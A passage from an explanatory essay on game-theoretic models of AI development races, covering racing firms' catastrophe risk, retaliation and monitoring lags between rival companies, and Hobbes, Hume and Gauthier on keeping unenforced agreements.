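Gan's inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates of what any company will do. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing firms would spend half their computing power on capability, then worked out how strongly the prize must reward speed for them to choose that share. The model therefore doesn't establish that real firms race this hard, only that if they do, impatience and external costs to rivals are too weak to explain it in this scenario. If the prize rewarded a lead half as strongly, the firms would spend 8% on capability, take about 29 months and face a 49% probability of catastrophe.

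The low probability of catastrophe under the common rule depends on a very long delay. A research share of 0.06% is close to a complete pause, and it delays the firms by more than four years. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the best limit would still leave a 47% probability of catastrophe. The result also depends on learning from safety research during the delay. Without that learning, slowing down would only lengthen the exposure to danger, and even the common rule would not slow the firms.

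Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe for racing firms instead of 75%. The common rule lowers that probability to 3.8%. Removing the reward for speed now closes 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second, an average of 44%, so in this case the external cost to rivals explains more of the gap than the reward does.

If the probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8%, the model no longer fits, because impatience and the external cost would by themselves push firms past the 50% research share. Gan notes that AI researchers' median estimates in surveys are between 5% and 10%, which would be too low for the model. But the researchers were not asked about a full-speed takeoff, so the model should use a higher probability.

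The fit also fails when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because 50% is then not an equilibrium, whatever the reward for speed. A shorter period concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so a firm that hurries spends less time exposed. If Gan keeps the original reward and shortens the period to 9 or 12 months, the firms put 95% of their computing power into capability, which is everything outside their safety budget. This may matter in practice, because the median forecasts Gan cites for the takeoff period range from 9 to 18 months.

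### More firms, one careful firm, or open publication

In Gan's model, each new firm brings its own computing power rather than taking a share of a fixed total. Two racing firms devote 11% of their computing power to capability and face a 53% probability of catastrophe, while four devote 95% and face 81%. These figures assume that each firm's share of the danger shrinks as others join. If every new firm instead brought its full share of danger, firms might devote less to capability as their number grew, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms mean more danger, although their model starts from different assumptions about resources.

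One careful firm reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If it cuts its research share to the common rule's 0.06%, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. The rivals slow down because the careful firm's withdrawal gives each of them a better chance of the prize, and so less to gain by hurrying. With a smaller prize, though, they could respond to a small cut by speeding up. All three firms could pledge to keep to the common limit, but each would gain by breaking the pledge, because the value of a month under the rule is only 0.25% and a racing firm requires 8.3%.

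Open publication has a much larger effect in Gan's model, provided that every firm publishes its capability findings immediately. All firms then work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead. If one of the three firms does more research, it brings every firm's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three did so, and it adds a third as much danger. Because the benefit and the danger shrink in the same proportion, the firm makes the same choice as it would under the common rule.

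This differs from the public knowledge in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams learn how strong their rivals are but cannot use the rivals' work. Real publication would also fall short of Gan's ideal, because a delay before publication gives the publisher a lead, firms can keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read the findings too. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the calculation, though they may be a firm's strongest reason to refuse.

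The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so Gan finds that it would not slow the race. Its audits might still lead firms to do more safety research. If every firm raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the racing firms would put the remaining 75% into capability. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, a large improvement, but it would fall to 4.1% if a common rule also limited their speed. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel between 26% and 34% of the benefit. The model does not represent the audits themselves, so it cannot show whether they would lower the probability to 53.6%.

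### When competition would favour care

In the models described above, firms with rivals are never more careful than a lone firm. A lone team chooses complete safety in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Under Gan's formula, a lone firm would choose the same pace as the common rule. The two firms in *Racing to Ruin* never stop earlier than a monopolist would. Competition does the least damage when firms gain little by cutting corners. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities both choose complete safety if enmity is no more than μ/2. Being first would similarly be worth less in a market where customers can easily switch to a better model later.

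Adding rivals to a race can make it safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. Emery and colleagues found that openness can also help if the leader is far enough ahead that the others give up.

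Greater danger can make competing firms careful too. In *Racing to Ruin*, when each firm can see what the other does, both stop immediately if the initial hazard exceeds the rate at which a firm tied with its rival could raise its profits.

Gan's firms could not profit from a reputation for safety even if customers wanted one, because their payoffs do not include sales during the takeoff period. Each firm also keeps the same research share throughout, so it cannot slow down on condition that its rivals do, or speed up to punish a rival that stops cooperating. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh allow both responses by letting firms change speed at any time.

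## When does the threat of retaliation keep rivals careful?

A firm that speeds up will face the same rivals later, and they can speed up in reply. If their reply would hurt the firm more than moving first helped it, the firm has a selfish reason to hold back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that leading American developers were coming to agree that AI might soon need a slowdown, but that none could risk slowing down alone. The threat of retaliation does little to restrain a firm in that position, because its rivals are already racing. The threat matters more when firms are already holding back and each is tempted to speed up.

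### How patient must the firms be?

Suppose two firms play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with one round for each generation of models. In each round, a firm earns *T* if it races against a rival that holds back, *R* if both hold back, and *P* if both race. Each firm follows a strategy called grim trigger, in which it holds back until the other firm races, and then races in every later round.

If δ is the discount factor, a firm that always holds back earns *R* in every round, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) today. If it races now, it earns *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

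*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, a firm that races gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so the threshold is 0.5. The payoffs in the earlier racing argument (4, 3 and 2) give the same threshold. So firms that would race if they met only once may hold back if they expect to keep meeting.

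*Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, treats δ as the chance that another round will take place, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). A threshold of 0.5 then means only two rounds on average. If a firm also discounts the future, its δ is the chance of another round multiplied by its discount factor. For example, if it values next round's payoff at 90% of this round's, and there is an 80% chance of a next round, its δ is 0.72.

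This low threshold assumes that the rival retaliates harshly. If the rival raced for only two rounds and then forgave the firm, the threshold would rise to about 0.62. A single round of punishment would never deter the firm, because it would gain 2 now and lose only 2 next round.

The rival also has to notice. If it took *k* rounds to find out, the firm would earn 5 in each of them, and the condition would become δ*ᵏ* ≥ 0.5. For an ordinary company with a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the threat would still work if discovery took six years.

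Uncertain detection has a larger effect. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, applies the discount-factor condition to states and companies developing AGI, and assumes that an audit catches a defector 80% of the time. With the payoffs above, auditing every firm in every round would put the threshold at 0.56. Auditing each firm in only one round out of four would lower the chance of detection per round to 20% and raise the threshold to 0.83. Young's proof does not adjust the threshold for imperfect detection, because it uses a theorem for perfect monitoring.

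A firm may also doubt that its rival will hold back at all. Suppose the rival either follows grim trigger or always races, and a firm that holds back against a racing rival earns 0 for that round. With δ at 0.9, the firm should begin by holding back if it thinks there is at least a 6% chance that the rival follows grim trigger. With δ at 0.6, that chance must be at least 50%. The threshold is lower when δ is higher because the firm puts more weight on the gains from future cooperation, which makes it worth risking one bad round to find out whether the rival will cooperate.

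Even very patient firms may race. If each expects the other to race in every round, neither can gain by holding back alone. Meeting the discount-factor condition therefore makes restraint a possible equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that firms will reach it.

### What if one lead could end the race?

Retaliation works only if the rival is still able to retaliate. Suppose a firm that races alone has a probability *q* of gaining a decisive lead, after which it earns *T* in every round and its rival can do nothing. The condition for restraint becomes

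δ(1 − *q*) ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the same payoffs and δ at 0.9, the threat works as long as *q*, the chance of a decisive lead, is no more than 44%. Above 50%, it fails however patient the companies are. The limit is much lower if the prize is larger. If the winner earned 50 in every later round instead of 5, even a 4% chance would make racing worthwhile.

Restraint can also fail long before a decisive lead is possible. Suppose both firms know that the tenth generation of models will settle the race. Neither can punish the other afterwards, so both race in the tenth generation. In the ninth, each knows that the other will race next time whatever happens now, so it has no reason to hold back. The same reasoning applies to every earlier generation.

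*Reputation and Repeated Games* describes a chain store that faces a new competitor in one market after another. The store wants to fight the early competitors to scare off later ones. But in the last market it has nothing to gain from a fearsome reputation, so it won't fight there. Fighting in the second-to-last market therefore can't deter anyone, and the same reasoning removes the threat from every earlier market. Economists call this backward induction.

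Restraint breaks down even if the firms do not know exactly when the decisive generation will come, as long as both know it will come no later than the tenth. If they can set no such limit, restraint can survive. The lecture notes *Game Theory* explain that trigger strategies can work because there is no fixed final period in which players expect defection. AI companies do not know which generation, if any, will be decisive, and this uncertainty helps sustain restraint as long as the chance of a decisive lead stays low.

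Real people may also not follow backward induction all the way through. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard Raiffa found in informal experiments that neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects behaved as it predicts.

### Developers who copy their rivals

The firms above work out their best strategy in advance. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers instead imitate whichever strategies have earned the most. The simulation has 100 developers, who race in pairs. Some always work safely, some never do, and the rest are reciprocators, who work safely in the first round and then copy the other developer's previous move.

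In the main examples, safe work costs 1 per round, while unsafe work costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast. In each round the two developers split 4 units of income from their products in proportion to their speed. The first to finish also wins a prize of 10,000, and developers that tie share it. A developer that always works unsafely has a fixed probability of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

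A short race takes 100 rounds of safe work, so the prize is worth 100 per round and matters far more than product income. A long race takes a million rounds, so the prize is worth only 0.01 per round. The table gives the disaster probability above which each statement is true. The table leaves out the chance that customers discover unsafe work and reject the product, which Han and colleagues also consider.

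| Statement | Short race | Long race |
|---|---|---|
| Developers earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe | 33% | 50% |
| Always-safe developers spread more easily than unsafe ones | 78% | 64% |
| Reciprocators spread more easily than unsafe ones | 78% | 25% |

The short-race figures come from the prize alone. Two safe developers get half of it each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets all of it in two-thirds of the time, which is equivalent to 1.5 prizes in the time safe work would take. Two unsafe developers split that rate and get 0.75 each. If the probability of disaster is *p*, developers earn more when everyone is safe than when everyone is unsafe if 0.5 exceeds 0.75(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 33%. But safe developers spread more easily only if they earn more than unsafe ones against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. For that, 0.5 must exceed (1.5 + 0.75)(1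 − *p*), which means *p* is above 78%. When *p* is between 33% and 78%, developers drift towards unsafe work even though all of them would earn more if everyone were safe.

Reciprocators do no better in a short race because they retaliate too late. One unsafe round puts the other developer ahead. The reciprocator can then match its speed but never catches up, so it loses the whole prize. Its retaliation affects only the product income, which is small compared with the prize.

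In a long race, product income matters most. Before counting the risk of disaster, two safe developers earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. When an unsafe developer meets a safe one, the unsafe one earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6. A reciprocator that switches to unsafe work raises its own income from 0.6 to 2 and lowers the other developer's from 2.4 to 2. Reciprocity therefore works here mostly by protecting the reciprocator, and it punishes the other developer only mildly.

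The 25% threshold is too low because the main version of the model assumes that a reciprocator that switches to unsafe work faces no risk of disaster from that work. In a supplement, Han and colleagues consider disasters that hit both developers equally. This raises the threshold for reciprocators to 50%, still well below the 74% that always-safe developers would then need.

Han and colleagues argue that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races, because safe behaviour can spread even when developers would earn more by being unsafe. But they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, so their advice could be wrong if a disaster also harmed people outside the race.

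An AI company has much less to lose from its rivals' retaliation if it expects the winner to take nearly everything than if it expects good profits from each generation of models. This is true even if the race lasts for decades, so whether AI development counts as a short race depends on how companies expect to profit as well as how many years it takes.

### When can two firms pace each other?

In Han and colleagues' model, a firm that starts one step behind never makes up the lost round. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh instead let two firms change speed at any moment, anywhere from a complete pause to full racing, so a firm that falls behind can catch up if the leader waits.

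Each firm's profit at a given moment is

exp(α*A* − β*B*),

where *A* is its own capability, *B* is its rival's, and exp is the exponential function. The number α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers it. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that races for a tenth of a time unit while its rival pauses raises its own profit by about 22% and cuts its rival's by about 10%. If both race, both profits rise by about 11%.

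A safety threshold marks how much capability the world can handle safely, and it rises at a fixed speed *g*. If *g* is 1/2, the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm's capability. The hazard is zero while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face the same hazard of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh allow the hazard to rise with the distance above the threshold, but the examples below keep it constant to simplify the arithmetic.

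Two firms that pace along the threshold advance at half speed, so their profits grow at a rate of 0.5. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of 1, but they face the hazard. Racing together is therefore better for both firms if the hazard is below the extra growth it brings:

(1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5.

A second cutoff, (1 − *g*)α = 1, is based on the extra growth a firm gets from racing while its rival's behaviour stays the same. The two cutoffs create three regions.

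| Hazard | Chance of disaster in one time unit of racing | Present value of racing together | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33% | 0.417 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.6 | 45% | 0.385 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.345 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 70% | 0.313 | Pacing, but not racing in every situation |

The values are multiples of a firm's current profit rate, calculated with a discount rate of 3 per time unit. Pacing together is worth 0.400 whatever the hazard, because firms that never cross the threshold face no danger.

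Below a hazard of 0.5, the threat of retaliation cannot sustain permanent pacing. The worst a firm can do to its rival is race, and that threat doesn't deter the rival because both firms would rather race together than pace together. This resembles the Deadlock game described earlier, in which neither player wants mutual restraint.

A "low" hazard is low compared with the extra profit growth from racing, not with the harm to the public. At a hazard of 0.4, which counts as low, two racing firms have a one in three chance of disaster during a single time unit. If profits grew twice as fast when both firms advanced, the lower cutoff would double to 1, and a technology could move into the low region by becoming more profitable, without becoming any safer.

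When the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Both firms prefer pacing together to racing, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which a firm has a small lead over a rival that keeps racing. The leader's payoff is 0.3448 if it races from the start, but 0.3396 if it slows down until its rival catches up and then races, because it gives up its lead for only a short period of safety.

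Grim trigger can support pacing in this region. The threat is believable because once a firm expects its rival to race forever, its own best reply is to race too. But both firms would be better off if they forgave the breach and went back to pacing, so each may doubt that the other would carry out the punishment. Fudenberg and Koh also describe a gentler arrangement, in which a firm that falls behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits for it if waiting is in the leader's interest. Getting ahead then brings only a temporary advantage.

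Above 1, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm with a lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival always raced. Pacing is still an equilibrium. This is the best case for self-interested restraint, but the danger must outweigh the profits each firm can earn from its own progress.

These results also depend on where the firms start. If they are already above the safety threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, losing growth while still in danger. With a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that two tied firms would wait only if they had raced past the threshold for less than about 0.12 time units. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about 0.04. Beyond those limits, both firms would rather keep racing, so an industry that could have stayed at a safe level may be unwilling to return to one.

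Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, because pacing firms would give up less growth. But when the hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because it keeps racing firms closer to the threshold. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

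The threat of retaliation can also hold the firms to a dangerous deal. If they are patient enough and their own progress is profitable enough, both can earn more by taking turns racing above the threshold than by pacing. Each tolerates the other's turn because it expects one of its own and because breaking the deal would lead to permanent racing.

### How late can the news arrive?

A company can train a powerful model long before its rivals learn about it. The monitoring lag is the time between when a company speeds up and when its rivals find out. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model stays hidden for a fixed lag *L*, after which the company deploys it and the rival sees it.

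Suppose one firm starts racing in secret. Its rival keeps pacing for *L* time units and then races forever. Firms can keep pacing only if this plan is worth no more to the cheating firm than pacing. With the numbers above and a hazard of λ, the plan is worth

(1 − e^(−*kL*))/*k* + e^(−*kL*)/(*k* + 0.5),

where *k* = 1.5 + λ. The first term is the firm's profit before the rival reacts, and the second is its profit afterwards. Setting the total equal to 0.4, the value of pacing, gives the longest lag that still permits restraint.

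| Hazard | Longest lag that permits pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 time units |
| 0.75 | 0.27 time units |
| 0.9 | 0.61 time units |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

At a hazard of 0.6, pacing is worth only 4% more than racing together. A firm that cheats for 0.09 time units builds a lead that its rival never closes. That lead keeps the cheater's profit about 4.5% higher than in a race that began level, which is enough to cancel the advantage of pacing. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 16% more than racing together, so pacing can last even if cheating stays secret for much longer.

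These lags are hard to convert into months. With a discount rate of 3, a payoff one time unit away is worth only about 5% of its value. If a firm discounted the future at 20% a year, one time unit would last 15 years and the lag of 0.09 would be about 16 months. But on that timescale, racing against a paused rival would raise a firm's profit by only about 14% a year, much slower than leading AI companies have grown. The useful result is that the permitted lag changes sharply with the hazard.

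When development is secret and both firms start level, joint racing is an equilibrium at any hazard and any lag, even where pacing is also possible. If each firm expects the other to race, neither reduces the danger by slowing down, because the other still pushes the frontier forward.

Shorter lags help keep rivals careful in this model, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside a company could shorten them by revealing the company's progress before release. In their *Racing to Ruin*, slow news causes a different harm by starting a war of attrition.

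### Which assumptions matter most?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. Real AI companies do much of their own safety research and can cut it to save money. The firms share a safety threshold, so each would benefit from research its rival paid for and might leave the work to that rival. If this halved the speed of safety progress from 0.5 to 0.25, the two cutoffs would rise to 0.75 and 1.5. A hazard of 0.6, which could support pacing at the original speed, would then be too low. But firms that could speed up safety research together would have another way to make pacing worthwhile.

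The model also assumes that a disaster ends both firms' profits for good, but many serious accidents would not. Suppose disasters could happen repeatedly, and each destroyed a tenth of both firms' future profits. When choosing between racing and pacing, the firms would then treat the hazard as a tenth of its real size. At a real hazard of 4, which means a disaster every quarter of a time unit on average, they would treat it as 0.4 and race, though the people harmed in each disaster might see the danger very differently.

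If a disaster hurt only the firm responsible, a careful firm would keep its profits and might win its rival's customers, so holding back alone would be more attractive. But a race would also be less frightening, because each firm could hope to be the survivor. Han and colleagues compared disasters that hit only unsafe developers with disasters that also hit careful ones. Sharing the harm made little difference in short races, but it made unsafe work more common in long ones because careful developers could no longer protect themselves.

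Some of Fudenberg and Koh's simplifications make restraint look harder than it is. Their model assumes that development has no direct cost, but a real company saves a great deal of money by training fewer large AI models. In the version with a monitoring lag, a new AI model poses no danger until the firm releases it, so a firm that races in secret runs no extra risk before its rival finds out. If accidents could happen inside the company, secret racing would be less tempting.

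To threaten retaliation, a firm must also be able to speed up. A firm that normally advances at half speed, for example, can threaten to double it. If a firm already uses all its computing power and staff to move as fast as possible, it cannot make this threat unless it first slows down and its rivals believe that it could speed up again quickly.

### What happens with more than two firms?

There are more than two major frontier AI companies, and they are in more than one country. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause. These include agreement among "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", with each lab checking that the others have stopped.

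Having more rivals can make a firm more tempted to race, because its share from staying careful is smaller while racing alone would still win it the whole market. Suppose *N* careful firms share a market equally, a firm that races alone takes all of it for one round, and nobody earns anything once everyone races. The threat of retaliation then deters racing only if the discount factor is at least 1 − 1/*N*, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten.

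Han and colleagues find a similar problem in short races. When unsafe work is still 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the probability of disaster needed for safe behaviour to spread rises from 78% with two developers to 94% with five. One careless developer can take the prize from all the careful ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. Reciprocators do no better than developers who are always safe.

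In long races, however, the threshold for reciprocators stays at 25% for groups of any size, as long as total product income and the cost of safe work stay the same. Reciprocators in larger groups work safely only if everyone did so in the previous round. A single unsafe developer therefore makes all of them switch to unsafe work, so it loses its advantage as quickly as it would against one rival.

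The threat of retaliation depends on everyone seeing exactly what happened. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) describes a game in which a public signal shows only whether anyone defected. If nobody makes mistakes, this signal can support cooperation in a group of any size, because any player who defects will set it off. If players sometimes defect by accident, the signal becomes much less useful as the group grows.

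Suppose each firm that intends to hold back has a 5% chance of racing by mistake in a given round. With two firms, these mistakes set off the signal in about 10% of rounds. With five firms the figure is 23%, and with ten it is 40%. Grim trigger would therefore end restraint among ten firms after two or three rounds on average. Deliberate cheating also becomes harder to deter as the group grows. In a group of 100, other firms' mistakes would set off the signal in more than 99% of rounds, so one firm's decision to cheat would hardly change the chance of punishment.

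Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, for any fixed level of patience, the amount of information needed to support cooperation grows in proportion to the number of players. If players rely on collective punishment, the patience required grows exponentially with their number. These results concern large groups and do not rule out restraint among four or five AI companies. But even a few firms would have to distinguish deliberate racing from an accident, a misunderstanding or an unexpected technical advance.

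Who competes with whom may matter as much as how many competitors there are. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the same kind of race on networks, where each developer competes only with those it is linked to. In the simulations, unsafe work became less common in both short and long races when a few developers had many links and most had few. Networks in which everyone had the same number of links made little difference. The simulations did not include reciprocators, so the improvement did not come from retaliation. The improvement may also be small among the leading AI companies, since nearly all of them compete directly with one another.

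Large groups sometimes cooperate. Sugaya and Wolitzky point to the federation of Quebec's maple syrup producers, a government-approved cartel with more than 7,000 members. It monitors each producer's sales and can fine those who break its rules or seize their syrup, so the others don't have to start a price war. AI companies that can retaliate only by racing can't punish only the offender. If one of five companies stops cooperating and the other four respond by speeding up, they raise the danger of a disaster for all five.

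## Can rational parties keep an agreement that nobody enforces?

Rival firms could promise each other to hold back instead of relying on threats, but signing an agreement does not change the payoffs. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a firm whose rival keeps the promise still gets 4 by racing and only 3 by keeping the promise too. A selfish firm would therefore sign the agreement and then break it, unless it had some reason to keep its word when nobody could punish it. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about whether such a reason exists.

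### Hobbes and the Foole

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), described life without government as a war of everyone against everyone. He wrote that covenants, agreements in which at least one side is trusted to act later, are only words unless force backs them. He argued that large numbers don't make people safe if each person follows their own judgement, because they get in one another's way and a few people acting together can easily defeat them. In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he says they need a power that can punish a breach severely enough to outweigh what the offender expects to gain from it.

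Hobbes then introduces a sceptic, the Foole, who accepts that people make covenants and call it unjust to break them. The Foole asks whether breaking a covenant might still be reasonable when it benefits the person who breaks it, especially if the gain would let that person ignore everyone else's blame and power. His example is seizing a kingdom. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent would be breaking a safety agreement to gain a decisive lead.

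Hobbes answers only part of this challenge. He thinks promises do not bind either side if neither has acted yet and nobody can compel them. The Foole's question arises only when the other party has already kept its side, or when some power can make the Foole keep his. Hobbes argues that keeping the covenant is then in the Foole's own interest. Nobody can survive a state of war without allies, and allies would have to be mistaken to accept someone who thinks it reasonable to deceive them. Staking one's life on such a mistake is foolish, even if the gamble succeeds.

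This answer depends on how much the offender needs the allies. Suppose the offender gains 10 from a breach and loses 1,000 if the allies leave. The breach is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 1%. Hobbes assumes that losing allies means death, so almost no chance of discovery would be small enough to justify a breach. But a company can survive losing its competitors' goodwill. If their cooperation is worth only 20 to the company, the same breach is worthwhile whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%.

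Hobbes answers the example of gaining a kingdom by rebellion by arguing that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to win, and that a successful rebellion teaches others to rebel. Neither argument would deter a firm that had good reason to expect a lead no rival could overturn.

Scholars disagree about which game Hobbes had in mind. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, find both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game too simple. Hobbes says that some people would gladly live within modest limits if they felt safe, which the prisoner's dilemma rules out. In an assurance game, people could reach a peaceful equilibrium by talking to each other. Schaefer and Sohn's own model assumes that people care how much they have compared with others, and are unsure how strongly others care about this. Distrust then spreads until everyone fights, even if hardly anyone enjoys conquest for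 its own sake.

A simpler example shows how distrust could spread among firms. Suppose each firm thinks its rival is equally likely to be any of ten types. Type 1 always races. Type 2 holds back only if it is at least 95% sure that its rival will, type 3 needs 85%, and so on down to type 10, which needs only 15%. Because type 1 races, no firm can be more than 90% sure that its rival will hold back, so type 2 races as well. That lowers the highest possible confidence to 80%, which is too low for type 3. The same reasoning applies to each remaining type, so all ten race, although nine of them would hold back if they were sure that their rivals would too.

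The process can also stop early. If type 2 needed only 85%, it would hold back, and so would every type after it. Schaefer and Sohn wanted a model that always ends in war, because Hobbes thought war was inevitable, so their result does not mean that distrust always spreads this far.

### Hume's sensible knave

The Scottish philosopher David Hume described a more careful cheat in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). His "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is usually the best policy and keeps most of his promises. He breaks one only when he would gain a lot without noticeably damaging the general practice of trust. Hobbes's reply works best against someone who admits what he thinks, but the knave keeps his views to himself. A firm could act like the knave by keeping an agreement in public while skipping one expensive safety test that no outsider could check.

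Hume doubted that any argument would satisfy a knave who saw nothing wrong with breaking an agreement when he could profit from it undetected. He observed that knaves often give in to one temptation too many and lose their reputations. He also thought honest people valued peace of mind and integrity more than anything the knave could win, but this reason matters only to people who already care about honesty. A company has no conscience, but its employees do, and they may refuse to take part or tell outsiders.

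### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, tried to show that even a person who cared only about their own goals would have reason to become trustworthy. He compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever best serves their own goals at the time, even if that means breaking a promise. A constrained maximiser keeps fair and mutually beneficial agreements with others who are disposed to do the same.

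Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, stresses that constrained maximisers cooperate only if they expect a better result than if nobody cooperated, given how likely the others are to cooperate. They therefore defect against a known cheat. But they would keep an agreement with another constrained maximiser even in the last round of a game, when retaliation is no longer possible and a straightforward maximiser would break it.

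The agreement also has to be fair. Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, minimizes the largest fraction of its maximum gain that any party gives up. Suppose a deal could bring one firm at most $10 billion and another at most $6 billion, and each extra dollar for one firm reduces the other's gain by a fixed amount. Each firm would give up half of its maximum, so the first would gain $5 billion and the second $3 billion.

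To find out which kind of person does better, Gauthier imagines a population whose members meet at random in prisoner's dilemmas. He assigns a value of 1 to the best outcome, defecting against a cooperator, and 0 to the worst, cooperating with a defector. The other quantities are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *u*″ | Each person's payoff when both cooperate |
| *u*′ | Each person's payoff when both defect, which is lower than *u*″ |
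| *r* | The share of the population who are constrained maximisers |
| *p* | The chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate |
| *q* | The chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one mistakes them for a cooperator, while the straightforward one sees the chance to exploit the mistake |

In all other meetings both people defect and get *u*′. A constrained maximiser therefore expects

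*u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′,

which adds the gains from cooperation and subtracts the losses to cheats. A straightforward maximiser expects

*u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′),

because they gain only by exploiting a constrained maximiser's mistake. The constrained maximiser does better when

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/(*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)).

The first part of the right-hand side compares the gain from cheating with the gain from cooperating. The second part accounts for the risk of meeting a cheat, which grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

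Suppose *u*′ is 1/3, *u*″ is 2/3, and half the population are constrained maximisers. The two parts of the threshold are then 2 and 1, so *p*/*q* must exceed 3 for constrained maximisers to do better than cheats. If they recognise each other 80% of the time and are fooled by 20% of cheats, the ratio is 4, and their expected payoff is 0.433, compared with 0.400 for cheats. If they are fooled by 30% of cheats, the ratio drops to about 2.7, and cheats do better, with 0.433 against 0.417.

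The next table shows the ratio they need in other populations. The right-hand column uses a *u*′ of 0.1 and a *u*″ of 0.2, so cheating a cooperative partner yields five times as much as mutual cooperation.

| Share who are constrained | Ratio needed with the original payoffs | Ratio needed when cheating pays much more |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| 50% | 3 | 10 |
| 20% | 6 | 13 |
| 10% | 11 | 18 |

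Because *p* cannot exceed 1, a ratio of 10 requires constrained maximisers to fall for fewer than one cheat in ten, even if they always recognise each other. If AI companies expect to gain enormously from being first, they would have to judge one another very accurately for constraint to be in their interest.

The result also fails if nobody can detect anyone else's disposition. Constrained maximisers would then have to treat everyone alike. If they cooperated with everyone, *p* and *q* would both be 1, so *p*/*q* would be 1, which is too low in any population. If they cooperated with nobody, they would do no better than the cheats.

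Even with good judgement, the first few constrained maximisers lose out, because they meet many cheats and almost no partners. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument works only for a single person joining a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone is rational and still choosing a disposition, nobody can take *r* as given, since it depends on what the others choose. It is then also a stable outcome for everyone to be a straightforward maximiser. The choice of disposition becomes an assurance game, with the same need for trust as before.

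### Looking trustworthy and being trustworthy

A cheat could do better still by appearing constrained until the other side has acted. Gauthier replies that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, though not with certainty. He adds that constrained maximisers have good reason to improve this skill. But cheats have just as good a reason to improve their disguises, and Gauthier does not show that detection will improve faster than deception. In the example above, raising *q* from 20% to 30% was enough to make cheating the better policy.

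Other critics accept that the disposition is worth having but deny that this makes each act of keeping a promise rational. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a well-known example. A robber threatens a man's family to make him open a safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not. A constrained maximiser may be in a similar position. Once the partner has acted, the constrained maximiser has already benefited from having the disposition, and keeping the promise would only leave them worse off. If they can still choose, they seem to have every reason to break it, and if they cannot, the disposition causes them to cooperate without making cooperation rational.

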